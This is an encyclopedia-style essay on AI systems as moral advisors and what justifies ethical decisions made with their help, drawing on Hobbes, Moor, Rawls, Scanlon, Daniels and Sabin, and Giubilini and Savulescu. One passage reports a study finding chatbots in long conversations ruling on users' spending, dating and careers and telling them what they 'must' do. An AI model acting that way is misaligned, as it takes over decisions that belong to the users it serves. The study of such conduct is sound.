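# Machine moral advisors and the justification of ethical decisions

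## Machines that advise and machines that decide

A machine moral advisor is an AI system that helps a person or a group work out what they ought to do and leaves the decision to them. Philosophers proposed such systems before anyone could build a good one. Most people who now get moral advice from a machine get it from a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Researchers disagree about how to design an advisor, how well present systems reason about ethics, and how relying on them affects people. Much of this disagreement is about what justifies the way a person reaches a hard moral choice with a machine's help.

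*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) describes a fictional man, Jason, who wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party. His sister-in-law called it disrespectful, they fought, and now he asks a chatbot whether he was in the wrong. His question represents a common kind of request, about a low-stakes quarrel on which reasonable people disagree.

The system can supply facts, such as what hosts usually expect of guests. It can list options (apologise, explain, let it drop), rank them, or recommend one, and it can give reasons with or without a recommendation. It can also put questions to Jason, such as whether he knew how much work she had put into the day. These outputs leave him very different amounts to decide. With a list of facts, he still has to do all the weighing himself, whereas with a bare recommendation he only has to decide whether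 to take it. A ranking requires somebody or something to have already settled what counts for more, although it looks more neutral than a recommendation.

Ayad and Mitra generated 690 requests like Jason's, modelled on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. They gave the requests to four language models, all now old, and none refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while the other three more often offered perspectives and suggestions without stating who was wrong. The line between a verdict and a perspective is blurry, and the two people who labelled a sample of the answers by hand agreed only moderately.

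### Advice, command, nudge and action

"Apologise to her" could be advice, an order or a plea. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes complained that people confuse counsel with command because both come in the imperative. He distinguished them in chapter 25 by the reasons offered. Someone who commands says "do this" and gives no reason beyond his own will, while someone who counsels argues from the good it will bring to the hearer. Hobbes concluded that a man can be bound to obey a command, for example because he has promised to, but cannot be bound to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it is his own. If he promises beforehand to follow the counsel, it becomes a command.

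If a hospital tells its staff to follow whatever the software recommends, each recommendation becomes a command from the hospital, even when it is worded as a suggestion.

Hobbes's account needs revising before it fits moral advice. He had in mind prudential counsel, such as a sovereign takes about war or a private man about his estate, where the person who ignores good counsel suffers for it. If Jason ought to apologise, it is mostly for his sister-in-law's sake, and part of the harm falls on her if he doesn't. So he may well have an obligation, which advice can point out but doesn't create. It comes from what he did to her, and he would have it even if he had never opened the chatbot. (Whether a reliable advisor's word can give Jason good reason to *believe* he has the obligation is a separate and much disputed question.) Hobbes's distinction between advice and command survives only in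 that advice offers reasons the hearer can examine and reject, which a command need not do.

What Hobbes called exhortation, or "counsel vehemently pressed", lies between counsel and command. The exhorter drops strict reasoning and appeals to the hearer's passions with metaphors and examples. Hobbes thought this a sign that the speaker wanted some benefit for himself, and he called anyone who exhorts when asked for counsel a corrupt counsellor. He also thought exhortation belonged in front of crowds, because a single listener can interrupt and question the speaker's reasons. A chatbot user can do the same, at least in principle.

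Nudging people means arranging their choices so that they tend to pick a particular option, while leaving the others open. A chatbot nudges Jason if it always lists the apology first, or if it drafts an apology unasked but never drafts a refusal. The chatbot gives him no reason that he could question, and he may not notice the nudge.

If the system writes the apology and sends it from Jason's account, it has acted for him without advising him. He may have authorised it to handle such things, and he may be glad of the result, but he had no chance to say no before the apology was sent. The decider, meaning the person or body that takes a decision and answers for it, needs that chance, and an advisor in the proper sense preserves it.

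Users can also give up the decision themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that might distort what people believe, value or do. Some users called the chatbot "Master" or "guru" and asked it to tell them what to do. Others asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged, and a few later expressed regret, with phrases like "it wasn't me". Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and Sharma and colleagues add that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. Still, these cases show that the wording of an output does not settle whether it works as advice, because a suggestion that the user has resolved to obey is, by Hobbes's test, close to a command.

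### Two senses of "AMA", and Moor's four levels

In this literature, the abbreviation AMA can stand for artificial moral advisor or, more commonly, artificial moral agent, a machine that makes moral judgments of its own and may act on them. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines* (2021), require that such an agent take in information from its surroundings, judge for itself what is ethical, and act on the judgment in new and complex situations without real-time human input. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), use the same three criteria, which they call interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) uses a third expansion, evaluating language models as "artificial moral assistants".

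An advisor seems to fail the last step of the definition of an agent, because it leaves the act to a person. But Formosa and Ryan count advisors among their "bots", and their early examples of potential moral agents include MedEthEx, a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas. One could defend this by treating giving advice as an act, but then every advisor is an agent, and the word no longer distinguishes a machine that tells Jason to apologise from one that apologises for him.

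The usual classification of machines by how ethics enters into them comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with ethical-impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. The next kind is implicit ethical agents, whose designers have built ethical considerations into them, typically safety or security. For example, a cash machine pays out the right amount, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near. Neither device contains any representation of honesty or of the value of a life.

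An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about various situations, determine what should be done, and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor's example is a normal adult human. He advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents, since nobody knew whether a machine could be a full one.

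Moor allowed one machine to belong to several kinds, and a chatbot belongs to at least two, since its answers affect people and its makers train it to avoid certain harms. Whether it is also an explicit ethical agent is harder to judge. Moor imagined programmers writing a large script of ethical information, but he also thought a neural network might acquire ethical insight through training, which is nearer to how language models learn. In an earlier version of the argument, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he required only that an explicit agent have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and he conceded that the line between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree. His test was to ask the machine to justify its decisions and compare its justifications with those of good human decision-makers. A chatbot is at least a candidate by that standard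 if it picks out the hurt feelings and the child's party, weighs them against Jason's freedom to dress as he likes, and defends the result. Formosa and Ryan divide explicit agents by scope. On their scale MedEthEx is a specialist, while a chatbot that takes moral questions on any subject is closer to the general-purpose end. These classifications don't settle how good a chatbot's answers are, or the long-debated question of whether a machine could be a moral agent in any richer sense.

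Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defines a moral agent, so it is open to dispute whether an autopilot, for example, is one. His levels also classify machines by how they handle ethical considerations, without accounting for what happens to their conclusions. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe an alternative by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who rate machines separately for sensitivity to moral considerations and for autonomy.

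Two separate scales, one for ethical reasoning and one for autonomous action, distinguish these machines. MedEthEx reasons explicitly about a doctor's conflicting duties but leaves the doctor to act. An autopilot flies a plane full of people for hours without any ethical reasoning. Formosa and Ryan imagine a self-driving car that acts on its own explicit, if crude, ethical reasoning. In an unavoidable crash, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because it is programmed to maximise total happiness.

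Whether a machine advises or decides depends on how it is set up, not on how well it reasons about morality. The same language model can do either. In a chat window, it can suggest that a user apologise to a relative. If the user gives it access to their email and a standing instruction to keep the peace in the family, it decides when and how to apologise.

### From decision aids to chatbots

Moor published an essay in 1979 asking whether there are decisions computers should never make. Most working programs came later, including ethical decision aids such as MedEthEx in the 2000s. Advice was never the field's main focus, however. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed the field, found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, and reported that the field emphasized machines that could act ethically on their own. Moor's treatment of advisors is typical in its brevity. He says he does not rule out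 a computer serving as one, then turns to robots.

Between 2015 and 2018, a few philosophers made the moral advisor a goal in its own right, as a way to help people make better moral decisions while still deciding for themselves. In the best-known proposal, published in 2018 by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, the advisor would apply the user's own values. General-purpose chatbots arrived in late 2022, and people began asking them for advice. Some used them much as the philosophers had proposed. Newsday reported in 2026 that Scott Criqui, a human resources executive near Kansas City, uploads a statement of his values and his personality test results to a chatbot so that it can "gut-check" his big decisions.

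For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. The researchers sorted these into nine domains, including ethics, which was not among the four largest. The smallest of those four had an 11% share, so conversations filed under ethics made up at most about 0.7% of the sample. That surely undercounts moral advice, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. Jason's question would probably have gone under relationships, which had a 12% share.

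Survey figures are higher, as expected when counting people rather than conversations. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for a social or personal purpose in the previous six months. That category is broad and includes entertainment, but 53% of the group agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven adult internet users.

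Many people seem to ask AI for moral advice without having decided whether it can make moral judgments. In the full results of the Elon poll (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 42% of the same users agreed that AI "makes moral judgments about right and wrong", 28% disagreed, and most of the rest took neither side. These results suggest that Ayad and Mitra are wrong to argue that anyone who asks a chatbot for a moral judgment must presuppose that it can make one, and so treats it as human without meaning to. People also consult horoscopes and coin tosses without deciding whether they can judge, and sometimes learn from their own reaction to the answer.

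Moor distinguished between whether a machine is competent to handle ethical matters and whether it is appropriate to use it. He wrote that a robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose for herself. He thought we have good reason not to let other people, let alone robots, make our ethical decisions for us. He allowed exceptions such as disaster relief, where human officials had performed very badly after Hurricane Katrina.

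A machine that only advises seems to avoid the difficulty because a person still decides, though it is unclear whether its advice can ever make a decision process justifiable or can only improve one that people are able to justify on other grounds. Suppose a hospital ethics committee has to choose which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed. It follows the recommendation of a system with an excellent record, and then has to face the family of the other patient. If it is a good answer to tell them that the system is nearly always right, the machine's advice is part of the justification. The committee could instead give its own reasons, or point to a fair hearing in which the family had its say. The advice may have helped the committee to see more and argue better, but the justification would then hold without any mention of a machine.

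## What makes a decision process ethically justifiable

Each of the hospital committee's three possible answers to the family rests on a different account of what justifies a decision process. On the outcome account, a process is justified by how reliably it leads to right decisions. On the reasons account, the decider must act on adequate reasons and be able to give them. On the fair-procedure account, the process must be public, open to challenge and acceptable to the people it binds. The differences are easier to see in a case with one doctor and one patient.

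I.M. Matters (2008), a magazine for internists, described a woman whose kidneys had been failing for some time. She came into hospital swollen with fluid and with heart failure that medical treatment no longer controlled. Her doctors explained at length why she needed dialysis, but she refused. She said she wanted to live but did not believe she needed dialysis, and her children asked the doctor, "Can't you force her?"

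Suppose a psychiatrist has found the patient competent, meaning able to understand her situation and decide for herself. Her disbelief might raise doubts about this, but we will assume the finding is correct. *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies* notes that competent patients in the United States may legally refuse most treatment, even for frivolous reasons, so the doctor cannot force her. The doctor still has to choose between accepting her refusal and trying again to persuade her. Accepting it respects her right to decide. Trying again might save her life, and might clear up a simple misunderstanding, but after enough attempts it becomes a way of wearing down a sick woman. MedEthEx is a program built to help with this choice.

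### Four separate questions about the refusal

Suppose the doctor accepts the woman's refusal and she dies. His decision was right or wrong depending on what he owed her, and he could have made the right one by luck. He was justified in believing it was right only if his evidence supported that belief. If an interpreter softened the bad news without telling him, he may have had excellent grounds for thinking she understood, and been mistaken. Blame is a separate question, because a junior doctor at the end of a thirty-hour shift, with no senior colleague to call, may reach a conclusion on poor evidence without deserving blame. A doctor who gives up on her because he wants to free the bed may deserve blame even if his decision happens to be right.

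The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* retells an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A dying patient in great pain wants the only drug that will relieve it, but the drug will also kill her. Most people think the doctor may give it whether he means to ease her pain or to hasten her death. Scanlon concludes that intentions matter when we assess how someone deliberated, but don't directly affect whether the act was permissible.

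Whether the process was justifiable is a further question, and the answer depends on more than the doctor's thinking. A decision process runs from noticing an ethical question to acting on an answer, and includes who takes part and how anyone can challenge the result. *Ethical decision-making for large language model use* (Fulmer, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) offers a typical set of steps for counsellors whose clients use chatbots: recognise the problem, assess the risk, consult, act, monitor the consequences and reflect. The steps are based on an earlier review of 38 ethical decision-making models, fewer than half of which included instructions for professionals to examine their own assumptions. Asking a machine for advice would normally belong to the consulting step. A hospital can consult very well and still decide badly, for instance if its staff record every refusal as final and nobody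 notices that there was an ethical question.

A justifiable process can also produce a wrong decision. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* separates the rightness of a decision from its legitimacy, which depends on whether someone with the authority to make the decision made it appropriately. We can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial as legitimate and still think the defendant did it.

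### Reliable results

The outcome account resembles a view Alvin Goldman defended in the theory of knowledge in 1979, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Applied to ethics, this view implies that a way of handling refusals is justified if it usually leads doctors to do what they ought to do, whether it relies on a wise doctor, a committee or a program. Utilitarians have a natural reason to think this way. *What we owe to each other by T. M. Scanlon*, a commentary on Scanlon's main book, explains that they can agree that right acts are the ones we can justify to others, but that for them an act is justifiable because it is right, and right because it has the best consequences. Explaining a decision to the patient would then be, like any other act, worth doing when it does some good.

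How reliable a system is depends on which cases are counted. Suppose a system gives the right answer in 97 of every 100 hospital cases. If 90 of those cases are easy and it gets them all right, it is right in only 7 of the 10 hard ones. A doctor facing a hard case in which a patient refuses treatment should care about the 70% figure. If refusals by patients who deny being ill are harder still, the relevant figure is lower, and nobody has measured it.

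Someone also has to decide which answers count as right. A hospital can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, but it can check moral advice only against somebody's moral judgment.

### Reasons the decider can give

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable method for settling conflicts between people's interests, comparable to the methods by which scientists weigh evidence. He began by describing the people whose judgment should count, whom he called competent moral judges. They have normal intelligence and know the facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to reconsider, allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine what each interest means to the person who has it. Rawls wanted to use these judges' agreement as evidence for moral principles, so he did not define them by their opinions. Picking them for accepting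 those principles would have made the argument circular.

He kept only their considered judgments. For a judgment to qualify, the judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the result, must have looked carefully into the facts, and must have given everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side. The judge must also feel certain, and other competent judges must generally agree about similar cases. If a third decide one way, a third decide the other way, and the rest cannot say, none of these judgments count. He also excluded judgments made by consciously applying an ethical theory, since nobody can honestly test a theory against verdicts it produced.

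The next step is to find principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts. Rawls set four tests for such principles. They should match the considered judgments, win acceptance after open discussion, and help with cases that still cause trouble. Finally, when one of people's judgments conflicts with a principle, they should sometimes conclude that the judgment was wrong. To justify a decision, a person shows first that the principles support it, then that the principles pass the tests. If pressed further, the person explains why anyone should trust the judgments behind the principles.

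By the time of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had developed this into what he called reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone has adjusted their principles and judgments until they fit together. The doctor might start with the principle that a competent patient's refusal is final and the judgment that it would be wrong to let this woman die over a misunderstanding. He could narrow the principle to informed refusals, or decide that the judgment only reflected his own discomfort. Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium* that a narrow equilibrium mostly tidies up the views a person began with. In a wide equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from outside ethics, and may give up some of their starting convictions.

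Critics object that beliefs can fit together and still be false. Someone convinced that killing at random is a duty could find principles to match. Defenders reply that screening out such convictions beforehand would require moral criteria that themselves need defending. Knight also cites an experiment in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise helped. Defenders say that people who know about such a bias can correct for it, though the experiment gives little reason to be confident that they would succeed. The doctor faces a more practical problem. People who start from different judgments may reach different equilibria, so he could justify a view to himself and still have no argument that would persuade his patient.

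In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for general agreement. To test a principle, one compares individuals' objections one at a time, so many small objections cannot add up to outweigh a large one. The objections need not concern well-being. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule that assigns burdens by race may leave a person exactly as badly off as a lottery would, but she can reject it because it is disrespectful to her.

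Scanlon's test applies to rules for how doctors respond when a competent patient refuses dialysis. Patients who meant their refusal could obviously object to a rule that lets doctors press them until they give in, and patients who misunderstood the treatment could object to one that makes doctors drop the subject at the first "no". A rule that allows one more conversation, about what the patient thinks dialysis is for, and then requires the doctor to stop is harder to reject.

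But neither philosopher quite holds the reasons account. For Rawls, a judgment is rational if justifiable principles would have yielded it, whether or not the judge had them in mind. Scanlon's test of wrongness likewise concerns what the principles allow, and a person could pass it without being able to state them. He comes closest to the reasons account when he makes the desire to justify oneself to others part of being a moral agent. The reasons account also requires the decider to have the reasons and be able to give them, and this requirement needs an argument.

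### Fair procedures where reasonable people disagree

Writing about health budgets, Daniels (2000) argued in *Accountability for reasonableness* that nobody should have to accept a decision that affects their well-being without knowing the grounds for it. He started from reasonable pluralism, which is lasting moral disagreement among people who all reason well. For example, some want to give the worst-off patients more priority than others do, and some will let many small benefits outweigh a large one while others refuse. Several countries had set up commissions to write principles for rationing, but the principles proved too general and unclear in practice.

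Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed that people who cannot agree on principles should agree on a fair process instead. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces the idea to an article they published in 1997 about American health insurers. In an update, Daniels and Sabin (2008) list four conditions for such a process. Publicity requires decision makers to publish the grounds for their decisions. Relevance requires those grounds to be reasons that people with a stake in the decision can agree are relevant. Revision, or appeals, requires decision makers to be open to changing a decision in light of new evidence and arguments. Enforcement requires some way of ensuring that they meet the other three conditions.

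Critics have focused on the relevance condition, which rules out prejudice but can leave a committee with relevant reasons for opposite decisions. Badano (2018) argues that the committee must then settle the many conflicts of value by intuition, which lets custom and vested interests influence the outcome. Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *The ethical canary*, accept that a fair procedure can make a decision more legitimate, but deny that this is strong evidence that the decision is morally justified, because some ways of sharing out health care are better than others regardless of how people choose them. They also propose checking whether a health authority's policies and individual decisions form a narrow reflective equilibrium. A coherent authority could still be acting immorally, but a lasting mismatch between its policies and decisions would be a warning.

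Daniels and Sabin had institutions in mind, so their conditions fit the intensive care committee better than a talk at the bedside. At the bedside, a scaled-down version would require the doctor to tell the woman why he is raising dialysis again, using reasons she can recognise as relevant. He would also have to be willing to change his mind in response to her answer, and let her bring in someone else if she thinks he is badgering her.

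### A coin, an oracle and a committee

Suppose the doctor tosses a coin to choose between accepting the refusal and trying again, and it happens to pick the right option. The process is still unjustified on all three accounts. A coin is right only half the time, the doctor has no reason for acting on heads, and the woman could hardly be expected to accept it. Rawls wrote that without knowledge of the relevant facts a just decision comes about "only by chance". Yet he also recommended drawing cards when several people have equally strong claims to something that can't be divided. If the two patients who need the intensive care bed have equal claims, the committee may toss a coin, and it can explain that it compared the claims and found nothing to separate them. The doctor can't give that explanation in the dialysis case, because there are still reasons to weigh.

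Suppose the doctor has an oracle, a machine that is nearly always right about such cases but never explains itself. On the outcome account, he should follow it, and he needs an excuse if he prefers his own less reliable judgment. On the reasons account, he can tell the woman nothing except what the oracle recommended. The answer is less clear on the fair-procedure account. The hospital could consult patients before adopting the oracle, publish its record and allow appeals. But the grounds for each decision would stay hidden, and a patient could appeal only by arguing that the oracle is unreliable for people like her.

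Rawls's competent judges resemble the oracle in that their considered judgments, as he defines them, state a preference in view of the facts without giving reasons. He was willing to use such verdicts as evidence. But he chose the judges for how they judge, including their habit of looking for reasons on both sides, and he still wanted principles that anyone could discuss before he would call a decision justified. If an oracle's verdicts matched considered judgments over many cases, philosophers could perhaps also use them as data for working out principles, but that would not help the doctor at the bedside, who has only the verdict.

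Finally, suppose a careful committee hears the woman, her children and the doctor, weighs what they say, and gets it wrong. The process can still be justifiable on the reasons and fair-procedure accounts, provided the committee had good reasons given what it could know and was open to challenge. It may also be justifiable on the outcome account, which judges the process by how often committees of this sort go wrong. But the committee is harder to defend if a more reliable process was available. If the oracle errs in 3 cases out of 100 and the committee in 15, a defender of the committee has to say what justifies twelve more wrong decisions. The defender could answer that a committee which gives reasons can find out where it went wrong, but on the outcome account this matters only if it reduces the number of errors. Or the defender could answer that the woman is owed an explanation even if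 that means more errors. Twelve more errors in a hundred cases is a lot to accept for an explanation, and few people would accept it if the errors were deaths.

### The main argument and the guideline objection

The argument that machine advice cannot do the justifying goes like this:

1. A process for making decisions that affect other people is justifiable only if the decider can give those people reasons that they can assess.
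2. Advice that the decider follows without grasping the reasons behind it does not supply reasons of this kind.
3. So following advice does not by itself make a decision process justifiable.

The conclusion is fairly narrow. The decision may still be right and the doctor blameless. Nor does the argument single out machines, since it applies equally to a doctor who does whatever a respected colleague tells him. If the advisor explains its recommendation and the doctor grasps the explanation, he does have reasons to give, but then the reasons justify the process, and it hardly matters where he got them. (Whether one may hold a moral *belief* on someone else's word is a further dispute, over what philosophers call moral deference.)

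Anyone who holds the outcome account will reject premise 1. The best support for the premise is Daniels's point that people should know the grounds of decisions that affect them. This point is most convincing where the decider has power over the other person, as a hospital has over a patient. It also allows for emergencies, because it requires only that a doctor be able to give reasons, and the doctor can give them afterwards.

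Premise 2 faces a stronger objection. Doctors often follow clinical guidelines without having read the trials behind them. If a patient asks why she should take a drug, her doctor can reasonably answer that the guideline recommends it, based on trials in thousands of people. She can look up the trials or ask someone to do it for her. So a proven record is a reason that she can assess. A doctor who follows a machine with a proven record would then also have a reason to give.

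One could reply that somebody could produce the reasoning behind a guideline. Rawls thought that following an everyday moral rule is justified in a similar way, if the rule sums up what the principles of justice imply for a common type of case. The doctor need not repeat the reasoning as long as it exists. But doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, because patients who took them did better. If results alone can justify a prescription, the lack of an explanation can't disqualify the oracle.

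A better reply is that the oracle's record, unlike a drug trial's, depends on moral judgment. A trial counts deaths or heart attacks, which doctor and patient agree are bad, but someone must have judged which of the oracle's moral decisions were right. This may be harmless where competent people agree, for example that a doctor may not lie about a diagnosis to spare himself an awkward conversation. Where they disagree, Rawls's requirement that judgments be stable implies that there is no agreed answer to score the machine against. A record of matching one side's answers gives the other side no reason to accept the machine's next answer. The dialysis case falls somewhere between, because nearly everyone agrees that doctors should correct misunderstandings and should not bully, but people disagree about how much persuasion is too much.

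A sound record gives the woman evidence that the doctor should, for example, try again, but it doesn't explain why he should. The doctor would give every patient the same answer, that the system is right 97% of the time, whatever the patient had told him. Suppose the woman tells him that she watched her brother spend his last two years on dialysis. He can enter this into the system and see whether the recommendation changes, but he can't tell her how her experience bears on the decision.

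So the objection partly succeeds. If evidence that the advice is good counts as a reason, premise 2 is false. The argument can then be saved only by strengthening premise 1 to require reasons that bear on the person's own case and that she can respond to. The people affected may not always be entitled to such reasons. A patient who asks why someone else got the earlier routine appointment may not be, but a dying woman whose doctor keeps pressing her to change her mind very plausibly is.

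### What the advice contributes

We can test what the advice contributes by removing every mention of the machine from the doctor's explanation and checking whether the rest still justifies the process. In the oracle case nothing is left, so any justification came from the advice and can be no better than the machine's record. If the rest does justify the process, the advice at most improved a process that the doctor could justify without it.

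*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin, 2023) describes several ways software could improve a decision process. A "moral observer" points out conflicts the user would have missed. For instance, someone about to start a washing machine may not know that the power grid is under strain and that the extra electricity will come from coal. The user sets a threshold for each moral value, say 80% for comfort and 75% for ecology. The system estimates how well each action serves each value, as a share of the best score that action could have earned. An action that scores 85% for comfort and 80% for ecology is acceptable. If every action falls short on at least one value, the system reports a dilemma. A "moral organizer" then lays out the facts and options, and a "moral expert" helps the user resolve the dilemma or rethink the thresholds.

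At the bedside, a machine observer might flag that the notes record four explanations of dialysis but no question about why the woman thinks she doesn't need it. The doctor asks her and learns that she blames the swelling on the hot weather. He can explain whatever he does next to her without mentioning any software.

The moral expert's contribution is less clear. One version proposes actions and lets the user choose, while another computes the most suitable action from preferences the user stated beforehand. If a doctor adopts that result simply because the system computed it, he has reasons for his general preferences but may have none for how he treats this patient.

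Advice can also undermine a process that would have been justifiable without it. Suppose the hospital committee reads the machine's recommendation before it meets the family, makes up its mind, and holds the hearing anyway. It can give relevant reasons afterwards, but it did not decide on those grounds, so it violates the publicity condition. Nothing the family said could have changed the result. Software can do similar damage by removing options before the doctor sees them. Tassella and colleagues would let an advisor leave out actions that score worse than some alternative on every value, which is usually convenient. But if the system has scored the options incorrectly and left out one more conversation with the woman, the doctor may tell her children in good faith that there was nothing else to try.

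## Advice built on the user's own values

A woman wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what kind of plastic it is or where the contents of each bin end up, so she guesses, often wrongly. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2018) collects cases like this, in which people fall short of their own standards, and proposes software that takes the values a person already holds, works out what they require in a given case, and advises accordingly. Such an advisor looks easier to defend than the oracle, because its user can point to a principle of her own when someone asks her for a reason.

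### Firth's ideal observer and the machine version

The design adapts an old idea in moral theory, that right and wrong depend on how a suitably placed spectator would react. Kawall notes that philosophers have read both David Hume and Adam Smith this way. Roderick Firth gave the best-known defence in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his account, calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with disapproval.

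Firth gave this observer six features. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts and omnipercipient, meaning that it can imagine and use all those facts at once. It is disinterested, so it doesn't favour anyone merely for being that particular person. It is also dispassionate and consistent, and in every other respect it is a normal human being. Firth made it omniscient because, if it knew only the morally relevant facts, somebody would first have to decide which facts those are, and the definition of morality would then include a moral view.

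Critics objected that no human being fits Roderick Firth's description of an ideal observer. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that a machine might come closer than we do, though the artificial moral advisor they propose has only some of the six features Firth listed.

A working system has to select its facts, so the advisor is neither omniscient nor omnipercipient, as Firth's observer was. It selects facts according to the user's values. For example, it looks up how a restaurant's suppliers keep their hens if the user cares about animals, but may not otherwise. Its advice is therefore relative to the user, whereas the verdicts of Firth's observer were absolute, meaning that they made no reference to anyone's particular opinions.

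The advisor stays disinterested "unless specifically instructed" otherwise. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that an egoist could tell it to put him first, and they deny that this would make it any less ideal. But this lets the user switch off disinterest, which was a large part of what made the ideal observer's reactions moral.

Giubilini and Savulescu keep the requirement of dispassion in full. The software feels nothing, though it may advise a user that anger is the right response to an injustice. They also keep consistency, which means that the same criteria and the same relevant facts yield the same advice. This is a weak requirement, since a system that always gives the same wrong advice also meets it. They attribute the requirement of being otherwise normal to the machine and its user together, since the user is normal but the machine isn't.

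### From stated values to a recommendation

Suppose the woman wants dinner somewhere close, cheap and good, and also cares about animal welfare. She can tell the advisor this. If she has no settled principles, it can ask her what she finds appropriate in various situations, work out rules from her answers and store them for next time. It then gathers facts about nearby restaurants, compares them with her criteria and recommends the best fit, perhaps with a ranking of the rest. Giubilini and Savulescu point to a phone app from the Humane Eating Project that already found restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food.

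An earlier version, which Savulescu published with Hannah Maslen in 2015, was more intrusive. As Erler and Müller (2025) describe it in *AI as IA*, the system would constantly monitor the user's body, mental states and surroundings. It could warn her that she was too tired to judge well, or suggest the best course of action according to her stated values. The user would rank or weight a list of values supplied by the programmers.

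The weights a user gives her values can change the advisor's recommendation. Suppose she gives animal welfare 60% of the weight and fair pay for staff 40%. One restaurant scores 90 for animal welfare and 40 for pay, a weighted total of 70. Another scores 60 and 80, a total of 68, so the advisor recommends the first. If she had weighted the two values equally, the totals would have been 65 and 70, and the advisor would have recommended the second.

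Researchers have since written prompts that make language models do parts of this work. One in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* asks a model to derive a specific precept for the situation from a moral value, or to report that the value is irrelevant. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives a model a profile of 60 moral values, each scored from 0 to 1, and tells it to judge a dilemma entirely by that profile. Without such prompts, chatbots can behave differently. Sharma and colleagues describe long conversations in which the chatbot ruled on users' spending, dating and careers, and told them what they "must" do without referring them to their own values.

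### What "if these are your principles" can justify

Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that whenever the advisor tells someone "you ought to do x", we can rewrite the advice as "if these are your principles, then you ought to do x".

A conditional like this can be true even when the advice is terrible. Suppose a landlord's principle is that tenants of his own religion come first. The principle implies that he ought to turn away a family of another religion, but he ought to drop the principle instead. He could follow it or drop it, and the advisor's output gives him no reason to prefer either. Lang (2025), who defends personalised advisors in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, concedes that their output can't establish a moral judgment unless we have independent reasons to trust the user's values.

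The conditional can show that a choice fits the user's principles, given the facts. This is useful to her and to anyone who shares those principles. If her vegetarian partner asks why she booked this place, she can cite the principle and the facts, and he can check both. The reasons account requires roughly this, provided she has followed the reasoning from the principle and the facts to the choice. But nothing in the design makes her follow it.

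The doctor with the dialysis patient is in a harder position. Suppose he gives saving life more weight than respecting refusals, and the advisor recommends that he keep trying to persuade her. If she asks why, he can tell her that the recommendation follows from his values, but she has never accepted those values. A colleague with different weights could get the opposite recommendation from an identical machine, without either machine making a mistake. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) notes that theories which tie moral claims to somebody's state of mind often struggle to explain how people genuinely disagree, and argues that Firth's absolute observer avoids the problem. The problem returns in the relative version. The two doctors disagree about what to do for this woman, but the outputs don't bear on that disagreement because each is about a different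 set of principles.

The doctor could enter the patient's values instead of his own. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest something similar for couples, where the advisor takes a partner's vegetarianism into account when the user books a table. The doctor would then have a reason that his patient could assess. But he has to decide whose values to enter before the advisor can start, and that decision is already a large part of the moral question.

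### Objections and replies

Giubilini and Savulescu expect the advisor to give some answers that its users find absurd. A man who wants to be altruistic in a strictly utilitarian way may learn that he should give most of his income to charity. They count this as a strength because the shock prompts him to compare his principles with his intuitions and move towards reflective equilibrium. He might conclude that he owes more than he thought, agree to give a third of his income instead of half, or switch to a less demanding theory that requires him to help others only when it is easy. This is plausible, but a man who settles on a third may have found a flaw in utilitarianism or may simply want to keep his money, and an advisor that takes its standards from him would store the new principle in either case.

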